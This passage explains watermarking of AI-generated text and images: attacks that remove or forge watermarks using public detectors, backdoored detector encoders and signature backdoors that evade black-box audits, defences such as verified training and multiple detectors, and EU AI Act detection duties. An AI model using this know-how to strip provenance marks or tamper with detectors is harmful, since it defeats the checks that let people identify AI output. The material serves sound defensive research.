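If a block has many possible versions, about half of them hash to each bit, so the model needs about two attempts to get the right one. Because the bits look random, choosing blocks this way hardly changes the distribution of the text. If the model has no real choice of words, the embedder leaves the wrong bit in place and the error-correcting code repairs it. The detector tries every position in a text as a possible opening, reads the bits from the blocks that follow and checks the signature.

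Text produced this way is undetectable only to people without the public key, which anyone can get. Soundness is strong, because unrelated text would pass only if it happened to contain a valid signature. Fairoze and colleagues also prove a form of unforgeability. Any text that passes must share at least one run of ℓ tokens with a genuine output, since otherwise it would contain a valid signature on a new message. But if ℓ is small, the shared run may be only a short phrase, and the theorem does not restrict the rest of the text. They note that the construction can be adapted to require a longer overlap.

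The scheme is fragile because changing one token in the opening changes the message that the provider signed, and changing one in a later block alters the hashes of all the blocks after it. If the encoded signature has 400 bits and ℓ is 5, one signature takes 2,005 tokens, and the robustness theorem applies only if 4,010 tokens in a row (around 3,000 words) survive unchanged. Putting several bits in each block shortens the required run, but a light copy-edit would still remove the watermark.

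### Why unforgeability conflicts with robustness

A robust watermark should survive small edits, even those that change the meaning of the text. If a chatbot writes "the company never paid bribes" and someone replaces "never" with "often", a robust detector still accepts the text, although the provider's model never made that claim. Under the strict definition used for digital signatures, where changing a single character should make verification fail, the edited text counts as a forgery. No watermark can therefore be both robust and unforgeable in that sense.

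*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) resolves the conflict by changing the definition. The detector should accept a text if and only if it is close to a response that the adversary received. This combines robustness, which means accepting every text close to such a response, with unforgeability, which means rejecting all other texts.

They achieve this with a robust signature, which remains valid for messages close to the one signed. It relies on a property-preserving hash, which shortens a string to a digest. Anyone can compare two digests to tell whether the original strings differ in more than a set fraction of positions. The provider signs the digest of a block of text and embeds both the digest and the signature in the next block, using an existing watermark that tolerates errors. The detector extracts them, checks the signature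 and uses the digest to test whether the first block is still close to the text that was signed. A forger would have to produce a signature on a new digest, which breaks the signature scheme, or make a very different text match an old digest, which breaks the hash.

Lin and colleagues prove that any such hash also lets one recover the exact differences between two close strings from the digest of one and the full text of the other. The detector can then rebuild the original block and show a reader, for example, that "often" in the altered text was originally "never". Readers can then judge the edit for themselves, which a yes/no answer would not allow.

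Unforgeability does not cover the last block, because no later block contains its digest. The theorems cover only substitutions, so they do not apply when an inserted word shifts all the later blocks. The digest also takes up a fixed fraction of each block's length, and embedding it in the next block requires text with plenty of random choice.

The scheme tolerates a fixed fraction of substitutions if detection stays secret. The public version embeds its signatures with the method of Fairoze and colleagues, and the fraction it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows. There is therefore still no publicly checkable watermark that is both unforgeable and robust to ordinary editing.

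### What a public detector costs in practice

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a public detector helps attackers. It tested two common statistical watermarks, each with one or two keys. The first uses pseudorandom numbers to draw each token, and the second makes words on a secret list more likely. Neither is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. The test texts were answers of about 360 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, except in the forgery tests, which used human answers to similar questions. The detector's false-alarm rate was 0.1%.

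The table gives the range of success rates across the four versions:

| Attack | No detector | Yes/no answers | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1–56% |

Yes/no answers from the detector helped attackers only a little, mostly by showing them when they could stop, which also reduced damage to the text. Rephrasing usually removed these watermarks even without a detector. Forgery, however, almost never worked without scores and often worked with them. Publishing a single overall score is nearly as risky as publishing one for each token, because an attacker can compare the overall score before and after a change. A provider that wants a public detector should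 therefore return only a yes/no answer.

Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise for providers that want to publish more. The embedder randomly picks one of two keys for each token. The provider publishes one key so that anyone can test a text with it, but keeps the other private and tests with both. In unaltered text, watermarked or not, neither key has an advantage, so the two scores should differ only by chance. Attackers who use the public detector change the public score much more than the private one.

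For a human-written text of 300 tokens, each score would be about 300, and the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 24. If a forger raises the public score to 400 and the private one stays at 300, the gap is about four standard deviations. The sum of the scores has the same standard deviation as the difference, so it also rises by about four standard deviations. A forger who can change only the public score therefore cannot trigger the full detector without making the gap between the scores equally easy to detect.

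To decide whether a gap is too large, the provider computes the difference between the scores for each token, randomly reverses the signs of these differences 50,000 times, and counts how often their total is as extreme as the original total. Combined with the ordinary watermark test, this wrongly flags about 0.2% of unmarked texts.

The test caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored the private key. More careful attackers aimed just past the threshold, where chance variation can hide the imbalance. When they saw the detector's full scores and changed 20% of the words, their forgeries fooled the public detector more than 99% of the time and got past both private tests up to 45% of the time. Careful rephrasing removed the watermark undetected in up to 99% of cases, compared with 81% for rephrasing without a detector. When the detector gave only yes/no answers, careful attackers did about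 as well as those who had no detector.

The private key protects through secrecy alone, without a proof of unforgeability. It also brings back the conflict of interest that public signatures were meant to remove. A member of the public who checks a forged text will usually see it confirmed as genuine, and only someone with the private key can show otherwise. In a lawsuit over the text, the key holder may be the company accused of producing it. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to regulators, investigators and online platforms, which would let someone other than the provider run the decisive test.

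## Watermark guarantees when the detector itself is backdoored

A platform or regulator that licenses a watermark detector has to trust whoever built it. The watermark guarantees described so far assume that the detector runs its specified algorithm, and that an attacker can at most query it or learn its key. A supplier who tampers with the detector can choose which marked items it misses and which unmarked ones it flags. The tampering is easier to hide when more of the detection pipeline consists of trained networks, because nobody can check a network's weights line by line against a specification.

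### Three detection pipelines

Milis and colleagues' text detector contains no trained network. It hashes each token with the secret key and the three preceding tokens, turns the result into a score, and compares the total score with a threshold. For a 300-token text, a threshold of 356 gives about one false alarm in 1,000. An auditor who has the key can recompute every step. The table used to split text into tokens was derived from data, but it is a finite list that two people can compare.

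To detect a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise, a detector uses a trained encoder to convert the image's pixels into the model's internal representation, then runs the trained diffusion network in reverse to estimate the starting noise. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) examines three such watermarks. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of circles in the frequencies of the starting noise, and its detector measures how closely the recovered pattern matches the original. Gaussian Shading encrypts many copies of a message into the signs of the noise, and its detector takes a majority vote over the copies. The detector for Gunn, Zhao and Song's watermark decodes a pseudorandom code. All three detectors depend on the noise estimate that the two networks produce.

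Generating an image from a text prompt uses the decoder, which turns the internal representation into pixels, but not the encoder. Testing the quality of generated images therefore cannot show whether the encoder has a backdoor.

In the third kind of pipeline, the whole detector is a trained network. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, who study watermarks for 3D scenes, write such a detector as

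D(content, K; θ)

where K is a key and θ stands for the learned parameters. They criticise systems that assume a publicly available detector, as four of the six recent methods they review do. Someone who has the detector's weights can search directly for small changes that erase a mark, or that falsely implicate an innocent person. Deng and colleagues therefore want the key to control which parts of the content the detector reads, so that the weights alone are not enough. This protects an honest detector from outsiders but does not protect its users from a dishonest supplier.

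| Step | Text detector | Image detector with an encoder | Fully trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the content | Split into tokens: fixed | Encode the pixels: **learned** | **Learned** |
| Recover the signal | Hash tokens with the key: fixed | Reverse the diffusion: **learned** | **Learned** |
| Weigh the evidence | Add up the scores: fixed | Match a pattern, vote or decode: fixed | **Learned** |
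| Reach a verdict | Compare with a threshold: fixed | Compare with a threshold: fixed | Compare with a threshold: fixed |

### What the robustness theorem assumes about the encoder

For a pseudorandom-code image watermark, let E stand for everything that happens before decoding: the encoder, the reversed diffusion and the reading of the signs. The detector is then

Detect(image) = Decode(key, E(image))

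The robustness theorem is about Decode alone. If the image came from a codeword c, and the code tolerates a fraction δ of errors, the theorem says:

if E(image) differs from c in at most a fraction δ of positions, then Decode accepts, except with negligible probability.

Some of these errors come from edits to the image, and the rest come from the encoder E. No theorem bounds E's errors, even when E has no backdoor, so the only evidence that the theorem's condition holds comes from measurements on ordinary images. A backdoored encoder can violate the condition whenever a trigger is present. The theorem then doesn't apply to that image, so the detector's failure doesn't contradict it.

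In the version of the image scheme with three positions per parity check, an unedited picture gives 7.4% errors and the detector tolerates 21.9%. Suppose that a backdoored encoder reverses some of the signs at random when it sees the trigger:

| Signs reversed by the backdoor | Total errors | Checks that hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 80.9% | Watermarked |
| 10% | 15.9% | 65.8% | Watermarked |
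| 20% | 24.4% | 56.7% | Not watermarked |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Not watermarked |

Reversing about 17% of the signs reaches the limit. At 50%, the decoder receives random noise, and no code could help. Codes that stay robust against someone who has the key and unlimited computing power do not help either, because their theorems contain the same condition on the number of errors.

Measuring the average error rate will not expose the backdoor. If one ordinary image in a million contains the trigger and the encoder returns random signs for it, the average rises by only about 0.00004 percentage points.

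Soundness is affected differently, because the decoder rejects any string chosen independently of the key, whoever chose it. A malicious encoder that contains no information about the key therefore cannot make the decoder flag an image whose author also had no contact with the key. To cause a false accusation, the supplier must build the key or something derived from it into the encoder. A single genuine marked image may be enough, because an encoder could store the signs recovered from that image and return them for someone else's photograph. Causing missed marks is easier because it requires no knowledge of the key.

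Undetectability survives in full. It concerns only the generated images, and the embedder does not use the encoder.

Liu and colleagues tested detectors with a backdoored encoder on three image watermarks and three widely used diffusion models. The detectors still recognised 94.4% of ordinary marked images on average, but missed 94.6% of those that carried the trigger. Liu and colleagues measured the backdoor's stealth against seventeen defences but did not prove it undetectable, so a better test might find it.

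The text detector has no comparable weakness, because it reads the tokens directly and only editing can introduce errors. A fully trained detector has the weakest guarantees. It has no separate decoder to prove a theorem about, so its false-alarm rate can only be estimated from samples, even when it has no backdoor.

### A signature check inside a yes/no detector

A detector that answers "watermarked" or "not watermarked" is a binary classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss watermark detectors, but their black-box backdoor works on any classifier. What follows is an inference from that general theorem, and no one has published it as a result about watermarks.

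If the supplier builds the signature check into the detector, anyone who holds the signing key can embed a signature in an image's low-order bits and make the detector report a marked image as unmarked, or a genuine news photograph as AI-generated. The soundness of the underlying code does not prevent this false positive, because the signature check overrides the decoder.

A regulator who can only query this detector cannot efficiently find the backdoor, because doing so would require forging a signature. The backdoored detector and the clean one therefore get the same score on every benchmark, including tests with cropped, compressed or deliberately attacked images.

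The inference has two practical limits. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, which would destroy a signature in the lowest bits, so the key holder would have to submit the original file or protect the signature with an error-correcting code. The guarantee also holds only against auditors who can query the program but not read it.

A company that runs its own detector as an online service can cheat without cryptography, because it can return whatever answer it likes. The signature matters when someone else runs the detector, such as a newspaper, court or social network that bought it as a sealed program. The supplier can then control individual verdicts without contacting the machine that produces them.

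### What an investigator can learn from one triggered image

If an investigator obtains an image that the detector wrongly cleared, it does not help them make another image that triggers the backdoor, because the signature backdoor is non-replicable. The investigator therefore cannot demonstrate the fault to a judge on a new image or build a set of triggered images to test other detectors. If the trigger were the same faint pattern on every image, an investigator who isolated it could do both.

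The one image is still good evidence. The signature covers every other bit of the file, so changing any single bit invalidates it, and the detector returns its normal output. The investigator can make a thousand copies, each with a different low-order bit changed, and submit them. If the detector clears the original but flags all thousand copies, ordinary error is a very unlikely explanation, because a robust detector's output should hardly ever depend on one such bit. This does not contradict black-box undetectability, which concerns auditors who have no triggered image.

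The same test can show how far the damage extends. Anyone with an archive of past submissions can change one bit in each and see which verdicts flip. An investigator who can read the program can more directly run its signature check on the archive. Neither method reveals who signed the images. An attacker could also use an error-correcting code to make the signature survive small changes like these.

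### Fixing the encoder and verifying its history

One remedy is for everyone to use the same published encoder. Users can compare a hash of their copy's weights with the official hash, so a supplier cannot substitute a tampered copy unnoticed. But publication does not show that the original was clean, and a backdoor in a shared encoder would affect every detector that used it.

If the encoder is final before the provider draws the watermark key, its output on an image made without any contact with the key is independent of the key, so soundness holds for that image even if the encoder is malicious. A provider who replaces an encoder should therefore draw a new key afterwards, which also makes any signs stored from old marked images useless. Drawing the key last protects innocent authors but does not prevent the detector from missing marks.

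Publication also lets auditors examine the weights, but no theorem establishes whether an audit can succeed on an ordinary image encoder, whose layers are all trained. The known white-box proofs cover only obfuscated networks, certain networks with a random, untrained first layer, and classifiers whose last layers contain added noise.

Certified random numbers, which several servers could generate together, would prevent a supplier from hiding a backdoor in the randomness used for training. Disclosing the random numbers afterwards is not enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their white-box backdoors remain undetectable even when the customer sees the randomness. Training would also have to be verified, because the supplier could otherwise tamper with the finished encoder.

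Verified training is costly and requires an agreed algorithm, but these are smaller problems for a watermark encoder than for a bank's loan classifier, because many providers could use the same encoder. The industry could agree on one public training recipe and pay for one verified run. Existing encoders would not benefit, because nobody recorded a proof of the training when it took place.

Verified inference guarantees only that a detector's verdicts come from a fixed program. The operator commits to the program and its weights, then attaches to each verdict a cryptographic proof that the program produced it from the submitted image. An online service could no longer change individual answers by hand or use a different detector for inspectors. But a program with a signature backdoor would also pass, because the backdoor is part of the program and the proof shows only that the program ran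 correctly. Combined with an inspection of the committed program, verified inference would ensure that the inspected detector is the one in use.

### Second detectors and added noise

A second detector from an unrelated supplier can expose a backdoor that no audit of the first would find, because the trigger for one should not work on the other. The right way to combine their verdicts depends on which failure matters more. The table assumes that each honest detector misses 5% of marked images and flags 0.1% of unmarked ones, and that their errors are independent:

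| Rule for flagging an image | Missed marks | False alarms | What one backdoored detector can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 5% | 0.1% | Missed marks and false accusations |
| At least one of two flags it | 0.25% | 0.2% | False accusations |
| Both of two flag it | 9.75% | 0.0001% | Missed marks |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.7% | 0.0003% | Neither on its own |

A backdoor in one of three detectors still does some harm. If that detector clears a marked image, the other two must both flag it for the watermark to be detected, so the chance of a miss rises from 0.7% to 9.75%.

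Two honest detectors with these error rates disagree on 9.5% of marked images, or 95,000 in a million, so a disagreement does not prove tampering. A hundred triggered images could easily go unnoticed among them. Flipping one bit in each of these images and running the detectors again would help identify the ones whose trigger depends on a fragile signature.

The table's assumption of independence is hard to satisfy because encoders trained on similar data with similar architectures tend to make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested defences that included replacing the suspicious encoder with another of the same architecture but different weights. They concluded that no existing defence reliably detected or removed the backdoor without making the watermark less useful.

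The encoders don't need the detection key, so the provider can run all of them and keep the key in a single decoder that it has written and checked itself. This avoids the new risks of sharing the key with several suppliers.

Smoothing each image with random noise before detection would defeat the simple signature backdoor, but a trigger designed to survive image compression will probably survive similar amounts of noise.

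Smoothing also uses up some of the watermark's tolerance for errors. Suppose the added noise raises the error rate on an unedited picture from 7.4% to 15%. Edits could then flip only about another 10% of the signs before detection failed, compared with 17% without smoothing. The watermark would therefore be easier to remove, even without a backdoor.

### Detectors without learned parts, and signed metadata

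A detector that only hashes and counts is the easiest to check, because two teams can each write a program from the same specification and the programs should agree exactly on every text. A single disagreement is evidence of a bug or tampering, whereas trained image detectors routinely disagree. An auditor needs the key to run this test, but with a split-key watermark, anyone can run it on the public half of the detector.

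An attacker could also add a hidden signature check to such a detector, but the check would have to be ordinary code that someone could read. Rewriting the detector from the specification would remove the check even if no one had found it.

Recovering a diffusion model's starting noise requires the diffusion network, so an image detector with no learned parts needs a different watermark. Deng and colleagues examine an older alternative, the spread-spectrum watermark, which uses an explicit key to spread a faint signal over many parts of the content. They present it as a baseline with trade-offs rather than a complete replacement. A provider who chose it to avoid a neural encoder would also lose the proof of undetectability that comes from pseudorandom signs in the starting noise.

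Signed metadata also avoids the neural networks. The provider attaches a statement that the file is AI-generated and signs it together with a hash of the content. Checking the statement takes only a standard signature verification, which many independent programs can perform. Nobody without the provider's signing key can attach a valid statement to someone else's photograph.

But anyone can delete the metadata, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Milis and colleagues note that C2PA, the industry's main standard for such metadata, does not apply to plain text. The news-technology standards body IPTC (2026) expects watermark detectors to let outsiders check images that have lost their metadata.

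The two methods can also check each other. If an image has a valid signed statement but the detector finds no watermark, the provider knows the detector missed one. The provider can collect such cases to measure the miss rate on real submissions. Someone using a backdoor would delete the metadata first, so this check finds accidental faults more readily than deliberate ones.

### What EU law requires of detectors

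Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine for non-compliance is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

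The European Commission (2026) explains in guidelines published in July that providers who mark content must also provide a way to detect the mark. The people who may encounter the content must be able to check it and get a result they can read. The methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, and robustness covers adversarial attacks as well as ordinary changes such as compression. Providers may use someone else's detector but remain responsible for it.

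The guidelines favour public standards that let any third party build a detector, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. Providers may temporarily use their own detectors where no such standard exists, as is initially the case for watermarks. A detector that anyone can rebuild is also the hardest to backdoor, but rebuilding the detector for a secret-key watermark requires the key, which the provider cannot safely publish.

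Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

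Under the Code, most images, audio, video and formatted documents need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so passages longer than 200 tokens need only the watermark. Signatories must provide a detector for every type of mark they use, normally for free, as a public specification, software or an online service. They may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because these watermarks are less reliable.

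Signatories must measure their detectors' error rates on varied content, including material without their mark, and as far as possible on data they did not use for training. They must also test how well their marks resist attempts to copy, remove or alter them. They run these tests themselves, before release and regularly afterwards, and may choose whether to involve independent experts. They may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A company that builds on another firm's model or detector may rely on that firm's test results.

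None of these commitments requires an outside audit of the detector's networks, or evidence of how the supplier trained them. The required tests measure how the detector behaves on samples, and by the inference above, a detector with a signature backdoor would get the same results as one without a backdoor. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, signatories must give it documentation and access to the marking and detection systems. The Code does not specify whether this includes the weights, so it is unclear whether the authority could do a white-box audit or only a black-box one.

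By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a common interface that sends each query to the relevant provider's detector. This makes checking easier, but each mark still has only one detector, so its result can't be checked against another's. Another option is a shared detector run by a group of companies. That would justify a more thorough audit, but a backdoor in it would affect the whole group.

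The Code's most useful provision against a dishonest detector may be that users can ask to download each result in a digitally signed form, with a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and the time. Bontcheva and colleagues also require free and unlimited access for researchers, journalists and regulators. An investigator could submit a suspicious image along with many copies that each differ by one bit, and collect a signed result for each. If the results contradicted one another, anyone could verify that the service had issued them, without trusting the investigator or the company.
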